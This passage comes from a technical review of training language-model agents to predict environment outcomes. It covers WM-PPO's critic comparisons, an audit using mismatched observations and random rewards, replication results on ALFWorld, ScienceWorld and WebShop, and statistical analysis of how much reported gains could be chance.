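**Training the critic.** The average of the four values, 0.46, estimates the agent's chance of success before it chooses an action. WM-PPO adds a loss of $0.5\,w\,(V_\psi(s_t) - 0.46)^2$ to pull the critic's value for the current situation towards this average. The critic still learns mainly from the results of real attempts.

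The critic often prefers the wrong action, and a policy trained on its preferences could learn the same mistakes. WM-PPO therefore tests these preferences against real outcomes. After each main attempt, it returns to three randomly chosen steps, tries a different action at each if the policy proposes one, and continues to the end. A pair of actions scores +1 if the action the critic preferred led to success and the other to failure, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both ended the same way.

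The method sorts pairs into three groups by the gap between their values. If the recent pairs in a group number $n$ and have an average count of $g$, the weight for that group is

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05},\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

Suppose the group with the largest gaps has 200 pairs, of which 30 count +1 and 14 count −1. Then $g$ is 0.08 and the formula gives 1.33, so the group gets the full weight of 1. If another group has 300 pairs, of which 20 count +1 and 17 count −1, its weight is 0.18. A group with fewer than 20 pairs gets no weight.

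When a ScienceWorld run omitted these checks and gave every comparison full weight, the agent improved fastest at first, but later its success grew no faster than with ordinary PPO. With the checks, the critic's clearest preferences became more reliable during training. By the later stages, the action it preferred had the better result in 84% of the large-gap pairs whose outcomes differed. Its preferences in pairs with smaller gaps stayed close to chance.

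One ScienceWorld task gives an example of a large gap between two actions. The agent must focus on a non-living thing, which commits it to that object, and then move the object into a box. Air is non-living, but the agent can't put it in a box. The critics from three runs assigned values of 0.03 to 0.34 to focusing on air and 0.54 to 0.80 to going to the hallway. When the researchers continued the task from each choice, the agent succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

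### How much WM-PPO gains

The table gives success rates for the policy acting alone, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with 60% more attempts | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| Extra branches, no comparisons | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Comparisons that train only the policy | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| The same, with action values learned directly | 84.4 | 46.1 |
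| WM-PPO | 87.5 | 52.9 |

WM-PPO beat PPO by 24.0 points on ALFWorld and 13.6 on ScienceWorld with a similar number of new steps in the environment. The ALFWorld lead probably overstates the benefit, because PPO's three runs there ranged from 52.2% to 70.1%, and PPO averaged 71.0% when the agent sampled its actions instead of always taking the most likely one. WM-PPO also has to replay earlier steps to reach its branching points. When replays are counted, it used the environment about as much as the larger PPO run, which it beat by 4.4 points on ALFWorld and about 9 on ScienceWorld.

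Part of the gain comes from the branches themselves, because each one is another real attempt to learn from. Adding the comparisons to the same branches raised success by about 10 points on ALFWorld and 6 on ScienceWorld. The critic's extra target added nearly 6 more points on ScienceWorld but none on ALFWorld.

The evidence that the agent needs predicted text is weaker. The network in the fifth row learned the value of each action directly from results, without predicting an observation. It scored 4.0 and 1.1 points below the matching version with a world model, but these differences are smaller than its variation between runs (standard deviations of 9.0 and 5.2). Predicted outcomes gave more reliable comparisons, though. In the group with the largest gaps on ScienceWorld, comparisons ranked the successful action higher in 85% of training pairs using predicted outcomes and 76% using directly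 learned values.

ALFWorld is also too easy to separate the best methods. Three refinements of PPO with no world model scored between 85.8% and 87.2% there, and PaW's prediction loss came close too. WM-PPO's 52.9% on ScienceWorld is more informative, because the best of these alternatives reached 46.5%. Both environments are text simulations, and all the agents used the same 4-billion-parameter model.

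The trained agents made fewer mistakes of the kind in the plate example. On ALFWorld tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object, agents trained with PPO put the object down at its destination too early in 41% of the attempts in which they had picked it up, compared with 17% for WM-PPO.

### Costs and errors compared with implicit training

Agents that compare predicted outcomes need extra computation at every step, unlike an agent trained by implicit world modelling. WebDreamer took 179 seconds per shopping task, about twice as long as an agent that acted directly. Imagine-then-Plan took a median of 14.2 seconds per step, more than half of it for imagining, and ran the policy and world model on separate GPUs. Lu, Gao and colleagues report 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 for an agent that only reasons before acting.

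WM-PPO moves this computation into training, where it used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO and each round took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. This is worthwhile if the agent will carry out many tasks or if real interaction is slow. ECHO and PaW add far less computation to training.

Comparing outcomes while acting also helps less as the policy improves. In the WM-PPO paper, adding one-step predictions to an agent trained with ordinary PPO raised the success rate of an early version from 68.9% to 73.9% and that of a later version from 89.8% to 92.5%. Even giving the later version the true outcomes raised its success rate only to 94.0%.

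Compounding error affects only agents that feed predictions back into further predictions. WM-PPO avoids it by predicting one step and using the critic to estimate the value of what follows. An implicit agent normally reads a real observation before each new action, so its prediction errors can't accumulate this way. However, it has no written prediction to inspect before an irreversible action.

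A separate world model can also become outdated as the policy changes. On ScienceWorld, one version of WM-PPO trained only the policy and kept the world model frozen. Late in training, the frozen model's clearest comparisons agreed with real outcomes 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% for a model that kept learning. The agent finished at 38.7%, no better than ordinary PPO, although this was a single run. Sharing weights between the policy and the world model avoids this problem only if prediction training continues during reinforcement learning, as in ECHO and PaW.

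One clear advantage of separate weights is that training the world model can't damage the policy's ability to act. In the RWML experiments, token-level prediction made the ALFWorld agents worse at acting. But to check its comparisons against real outcomes, WM-PPO needs an environment that lets the agent return to an earlier step and try another action. Live websites rarely allow this, and ECHO and PaW don't require it.

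## Does learning to predict cause the better choices?

An agent can act better after prediction training for reasons unrelated to its predictions. The training also gives it more exposure to the environment's text, practice with a fixed reply format and more weight updates. The comparison agent may have been badly trained, or the higher score may be luck. Testing each of these explanations requires a separate control.

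| Rival explanation | Control that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The agent saw more of the environment's text | Train on real observations that belong to other actions |
| The agent learned the reply format | Compare it with an agent that already follows the format |
| The agent's weights had more updates | Give the comparison agent equally many updates from a signal that carries no information |
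| The comparison agent was weak | Tune both agents equally hard, and let other teams repeat the experiment |
| Chance | Repeat the training several times and test on many tasks |

Some earlier experiments included one of these controls. Shuffling the observations removed most of PaW's gain, and rewarding only well-formed output barely improved RWML's model. In September 2026, Che and colleagues published an audit that tests both wrong observations and an uninformative reward.

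### Two training methods and their controls

The audit covers two ways of training a model to predict. One, RWML, rewards predictions that are close in meaning to the target.

The other is self-distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes a prediction. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that has already read the real next observation in its prompt. At each token of the prediction, training pulls the student's probabilities $P$ and the teacher's probabilities $Q$ together by minimizing

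$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Only the student changes. It learns to give high probability to what the teacher could simply read.

Che and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 transitions from ALFWorld, and did the same for ScienceWorld with the reward-based method. They varied only the training signal.

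- **True observations.** The target is what the environment returned.
- **Mismatched observations.** The target is a real observation from another transition. After the agent picks up a cloth, for instance, the target might report that a drawer is open. In self-distillation, the teacher reads the wrong observation.
- **Coin flip.** Each prediction earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it says. This condition applies only to the reward-based method.

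A model trained on mismatched observations can learn the environment's vocabulary and sentence patterns but not which outcome follows which action. A reward decided by a coin flip contains no information about the environment. No agent received a task reward, and within each environment all the reward-trained agents had the same number of updates (622 in ALFWorld and 625 in ScienceWorld).

Each agent then made 64 attempts at every test task. From these, the researchers estimated pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, it is

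$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A task with four successes in 64 attempts contributes 6.25% to pass@1, about 42% to pass@8 and 100% to pass@64. Pass@1 is the success rate a user gets from a single attempt, while pass@64 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in 64 attempts.

### Wrong observations worked almost as well

The table gives results on ALFWorld with and without a list of permitted actions in the prompt, and on ScienceWorld, which has no such list. Each task cell gives pass@1, then pass@64. Prediction accuracy is the share of 1,200 new transitions for which a judge model accepted the predicted effect of the action.

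| Training | ALFWorld with list | ALFWorld without list | Prediction accuracy, ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Prediction accuracy, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 56.2 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 45.8 | 0.7 / 9.5 | 36.7 |
| Reward, true observations | 37.3 / 83.9 | 9.0 / 52.9 | 57.0 | 1.7 / 11.5 | 71.7 |
| Reward, mismatched observations | 34.6 / 83.2 | 14.5 / 70.8 | 27.3 | 1.1 / 14.5 | 10.1 |
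| Coin flip | 30.4 / 87.2 | 14.3 / 74.1 | 52.8 | 1.3 / 16.0 | 33.9 |
| Distillation, true observations | 29.3 / 73.0 | 4.8 / 44.9 | 59.1 | – | – |
| Distillation, mismatched observations | 26.7 / 75.6 | 4.9 / 40.2 | 43.8 | – | – |

On ALFWorld with the list, training on true observations more than tripled single-attempt success. Training on mismatched observations produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the agent much worse at prediction. The coin flip produced 73%. In self-distillation, mismatched observations produced 85% of the gain.

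Without the list, the agent that had seen true observations did worst of the three reward-trained agents, even though knowledge of what actions do ought to matter more when an agent has to compose a valid command itself. ScienceWorld is a weak test of single-attempt success because every agent stayed below 2%, but prediction accuracy nearly doubled there with little effect on the tasks.

The trained agents also improved in other ways. Before training, 63% of the agent's ALFWorld steps with the list executed no action, because the reply was malformed or the action was impossible at that moment. That share fell to 19% after training with true observations, 14% with mismatched ones and 20% with the coin flip. The share of steps spent repeating a cycle of observations and actions fell from 25% to 2–3%.

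In one transcript, an agent succeeds by taking an action it predicted would fail. The agent, which was trained on mismatched observations, has to heat an apple. Holding the apple in front of an open microwave that contains an egg, it reasons that heating the apple there won't work because there is no apple inside. It considers the stove, then decides to try the microwave anyway. The apple heats, and the agent completes the task in 14 steps.

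Che and colleagues also compared two of the agents at 710 fixed decision points, measuring how strongly each favoured the true next observation over a wrong one. The agent trained on true observations favoured the true one more strongly than the agent trained on mismatched observations did. The difference was 9.19 in log-probability (95% interval 7.65 to 10.71), or a factor of roughly 10,000 in the odds. The two agents had learned very different things about the environment, but after reasoning at length they chose similar actions.

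### How a random reward can help

When a group of eight predictions is scored by coin flips, the scores are not all the same 99.2% of the time ($1 - 2 \times 0.5^8$), so GRPO keeps updating the model on almost every transition. RWML's format-only reward stops producing updates once every prediction is well formed. The coin flip is therefore a better control for the effects of GRPO itself.

A coin flip favours no particular response on average, so something else must explain the improvement, but the audit does not establish what. The GRPO training included a small bonus for varied output, which may have helped the agent leave its loops and try other actions. The coin-flip agent did write longer replies than the untrained one (150 tokens per step against 113). But self-distillation also reduced loops and failed actions without such a bonus.

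Formatting probably accounts for part of the change. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* reports that Qwen3-32B completed 13.5% of ALFWorld games when its actions had to appear in the required tags. Its score rose to 48.5%, without further training, when its usual tool-call format was also accepted.

Some evidence suggests that correct content also helped. Che and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores within each group of predictions, so the scores no longer showed which predictions were good. On ALFWorld with the list, this lowered single-attempt success by 8.9 points with true observations as targets and by 2.8 points with mismatched ones. Giving each prediction its own score therefore raised success by about 6 points more when the targets were true. Without the list, shuffling lowered success by 2.8 and 3.4 points, respectively, so the advantage disappeared.

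### What the audit can establish

Che and colleagues conclude that gains from this kind of training "cannot be attributed solely to improved environment prediction". They also propose that true observations mainly raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while the training process itself widens the range of tasks the agent can solve. The first claim is well supported. The second fits the results on ALFWorld with the list, where true observations gave the best pass@1, but not the results without it, where they gave a lower pass@1 than the coin flip.

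The audit reports no repeated training runs. Its intervals for the pass@$k$ curves come from resampling the tasks, so they leave out variation between training runs. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, three RWML runs on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the audit's runs vary as much, the 2.75-point gap between true and mismatched observations has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% range from −3 to about +9. Correct content might then account for anywhere from none to about a third of the 25.8-point gain.

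The results with shuffled scores also suggest how much runs can differ. Neither shuffled scores nor coin flips contain information about which prediction was better, but the agent with shuffled scores from true observations solved 71.5% of tasks within 64 attempts, while the coin-flip agent solved 87.2%. Some of this gap may arise because different transitions produce updates for the two agents. Still, the 15.7-point gap is larger than any pass@64 gap between the true and mismatched agents on ALFWorld with the list.

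The paper also tests coin-flip rewards on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks shown to the agent as screenshots. Out of 201 tasks, the number solved within 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 extra tasks ($p = 0.041$). The paper reports this as a 14.3% gain, relative to the starting score. Single-attempt success rose by only 1.2 points. The test did not include an agent trained on true observations, so it shows that random rewards can help on the web too, but not whether real prediction would have helped more.

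All the models in the audit belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on mathematical reasoning by Rulin Shao and colleagues, found that random rewards could greatly improve Qwen models but often did nothing for Llama models. The audit may therefore overstate the effect coin-flip rewards would have on other model families.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Che and colleagues compare every trained agent with an untrained one that wastes most of its steps, so almost any training that breaks its bad habits could help. Agents that have learned from demonstrations or a task reward have already lost many of these habits. This may be why training on mismatched observations worked so well in the audit but so poorly with PaW, where both agents were also learning from a task reward. The audit undermines the claim that RWML's large gain over an untrained model comes mainly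 from better predictions. It is much less informative about the smaller gains of Zhang and colleagues over imitation, because it does not test their supervised training with mismatched observations.

### Implicit world modelling in other hands

Several teams have used implicit world modelling (IWM) as a baseline for their own methods. Each cell below gives the success rate without prediction training, then with it. The last row uses PaW's joint loss, while the others use a separate prediction stage or dataset.

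| Source | Model | Other training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* | Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen3-8B on tau²-bench | Imitation | 82.5 → 83.1 | – | – | tau²-bench: 43.7 → 43.3 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Brief imitation | 12.0 → 3.1 | 4.2 → 2.1 | – | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Brief imitation | 28.4 → 49.6 | 11.3 → 9.1 | – | – |
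| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Brief imitation, GRPO | 74.0 → 76.8 | 59.4 → 67.2 | – | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Brief imitation, GRPO | 84.6 → 86.7 | 70.6 → 73.2 | – | – |
| Ge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 69.5 → 72.2 | 67.5 → 61.6 | 27.2 → 26.2 | Sokoban: 58.2 → 60.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 72.5 → 74.2 | 55.0 → 51.1 | 24.3 → 24.0 | Sokoban: 60.4 → 57.3 |
| *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* | Qwen3-4B | PPO, with PaW's loss | 63.5 → 85.4 | – | 39.3 → 35.6 | – |

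IWM came out ahead in nine of these 18 comparisons, which exclude the PaW row, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it ahead in all 24 of theirs. It helped in six of seven cases on ALFWorld but only two of six on WebShop, where they had reported their largest gain.

Zhang and colleagues' imitation baseline may have been weak. Their imitation agent completed 78.1% of familiar ALFWorld tasks and 64.1% of unfamiliar ones, and their IWM agent completed 82.8% and 70.3%. The RWML researchers used the same 7B Qwen model, and their imitation agent outscored both, completing 84.9% and 77.6%. Adding prediction to that stronger agent raised its score by less than one percentage point on either set.

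However, the RWML researchers describe combining predictions and expert actions into one training dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on predictions first and then on expert actions. With only three runs, the result on familiar tasks is also compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of nearly 5, so it does not rule out the original gain of 4.7. On tau²-bench, the average was unchanged, but success fell from 48.3% to 40.8% on retail tasks and rose from 38.3% to 46.7% on airline tasks.

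In Cai and colleagues' results, the direction of the effect depends on model size. After brief imitation on 32 demonstrations, prediction training lowered the 1.5B model's ALFWorld score by 8.9 points and raised the 7B model's by 21.2. Both differences are more than five standard errors from zero. Perhaps the larger model, unlike the small one, kept its ability to act and could use what it had learned. On WebShop, even the 7B model did slightly worse with prediction training. After GRPO, IWM scored higher in all four comparisons, but only the 7.8-point gain on WebShop is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

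Ge and colleagues changed the recipe most. To keep the comparison with their own method fair, they left out expert demonstrations and built the prediction data from the untrained model's attempts. They ran the model four times on each task, kept the attempt with the highest score and took three steps from it. They trained on these steps once and went straight to GRPO, with no imitation in between. The untrained Qwen agent completed about one WebShop task in 2,000, so even its best attempts were nearly all failures. This may be why WebShop performance fell by 5.9 points for Qwen and 3.8 for Llama. Repeated tests of one fixed Qwen agent on WebShop varied by about 1.2 points, so test variation is unlikely to explain Qwen's drop, although an unlucky training run could. These results show that a reduced version of the prediction stage does little to prepare an agent for GRPO, but not that the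 full version fails.

The PaW comparison has the most mixed results. On ALFWorld, adding PaW's loss to PPO raised the score by 21.9 points after 36 rounds of training. By round 55 the gap had shrunk to 8.1 points (93.1% against 85.0%), so much of the benefit was faster learning. PPO's scores at round 36 also varied widely between runs, and PaW was run only once.

On ScienceWorld, PaW's published weight for prediction raised the share of the agent's replies without an action tag from 0.8% to 78% within four rounds, and the agent's final success rate was 6.0%. The researchers also tried half and a quarter of that weight. The table gives the better of those two results, which was still below plain PPO. The published weight may not have suited their set-up, because they also trained with adapter weights, a higher learning rate and PPO instead of GRPO.

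Liu and colleagues also found a benefit on ALFWorld, where their Qwen3-8B agent scored 11.4 points higher with IWM than with imitation. Their IWM scores on ALFWorld and WebShop for the two older models are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so those scores may not be independent evidence.

### How much could be chance?

The ALFWorld scores of Zhang and colleagues all match multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they tested each agent on 128 episodes. For the 7B Qwen model, imitation's 78.1% is then 100 successes and IWM's 82.8% is 106. If the two sets of episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

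$$\sqrt{\frac{0.781 \times 0.219}{128} + \frac{0.828 \times 0.172}{128}} \approx 0.049.$$

A gain of 4.7 points with a standard error of 4.9 has a 95% range of about −5 to +14 points, which includes zero.

If both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task could be more informative than comparing their average success rates. Suppose IWM solved 14 tasks that imitation failed, and imitation solved 8 that IWM failed. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 29% of the time. If IWM instead solved every task that imitation solved plus 6 more, that chance would be 3%. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the published averages because both produce the same two success rates.

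On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, the 8B Llama succeeded on 14 instead of eight, a gain of 3.6 points with a standard error of 2.7. Some other gains are harder to attribute to chance. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the same model went from 81 successes to 100, a gain of 14.8 points with a standard error of 5.6. But this was the largest of nine out-of-domain gains, so luck is a more likely explanation than it would be for a single test. After a simple correction for nine comparisons, the probability of a result this extreme by chance alone is about 7%. The 3B Llama's gain of 18.4 points on WebShop would be about three standard errors from zero even if the test had only 128 episodes.

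IWM beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, so the argument doesn't depend on any single result. If training on predictions had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of 24 wins would be one in 16.8 million.

The 24 comparisons are not independent, though. In each environment, all three models learned from the same expert demonstrations, and two of the three are Llama models. The same team also chose the training budget and wrote the code for every comparison. If the imitation agents in one environment had too few demonstrations or a poor learning rate, all three baseline scores there would be too low. A fault common to the whole study would affect all 24 comparisons.

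A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors weaken the evidence. If each of $m$ gains has a standard error $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}.$$

The 24 gains average 5.0 points, and each has a standard error of 5 points. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 1.0 and would be about five standard errors from zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the average rises to 2.4, and the average is only about two standard errors from zero. The 0.2 is an assumption, since we can't calculate the true correlation from the published scores.

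It is more cautious to count each environment as one coin toss. Eight wins out of eight would still happen by luck only once in 256 trials, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the original results. But this count can't separate the effect of learning about outcomes from the effect of anything else that the IWM agents had and the imitation agents lacked.

Larger tests would help reduce the remaining uncertainty. A study needs about 900 independent episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. It also needs several training runs, because testing one agent on more episodes can't show whether another training run would give the same result.

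### Larger models and harder environments

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and many took place in text games. None trained one of the strongest agents of late 2026, so any conclusion about such agents is an extrapolation.

The largest models trained directly with IWM are the 70B Llama and the 72B Qwen, both from 2024. On WebArena-Lite, they gained five and eight tasks out of 165 over imitation. The larger gain is 4.9 points with a standard error of 3.9, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the benefit holds at this size.

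*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports larger gains for a newer 35B model but does not control for the effects of reinforcement learning itself. After the audit, natural comparisons would be a version of the same model trained with random rewards and another trained on mismatched observations.

Some of the known benefits should shrink as agents get stronger. The 7B agent in the audit had a lot to gain from no longer writing invalid actions or getting stuck in loops. An agent that seldom makes those mistakes has little to gain from training that removes them, whether the training signal is a true observation or a coin flip.

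Text games can also make a strong model look worse than it is. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, GPT-5 with no special training completed 49.3% of ALFWorld tasks, while the 7B model reached 87.9% after training with RWML and the task reward. On tau²-bench's customer-service tasks, GPT-5 did better, scoring 59.3% against 43.7% for the fully trained 8B model. Knowing ALFWorld's commands and rules helps a model succeed there, and a small model can learn them from a few thousand games. Customer service depends more on abilities that the small model lacks and did not gain by learning to predict outcomes. A large gain on ALFWorld is therefore a poor guide to the gain on broader work.

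Strong agents may still get some benefit from prediction training. General training can't teach even a capable agent how one company's internal software responds to a particular command. Cai and colleagues' 7B model also came through prediction training much better than their 1.5B model on ALFWorld, so such training may damage large models less than small ones. A strong agent in unfamiliar software might then learn useful rules from its own failed actions with little harm to its other abilities.

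Harder environments have the opposite problem, because more of what they return is unpredictable or irrelevant. ScienceWorld's observations are much longer than ALFWorld's. In ScienceWorld, PaW's loss failed to help, and Che and colleagues' agent learned to predict far better without becoming competent at the tasks. The most informative test for a frontier agent would use software the agent has never seen. It would compare a version trained on true observations with one trained on mismatched observations, after both had learned to act reliably.
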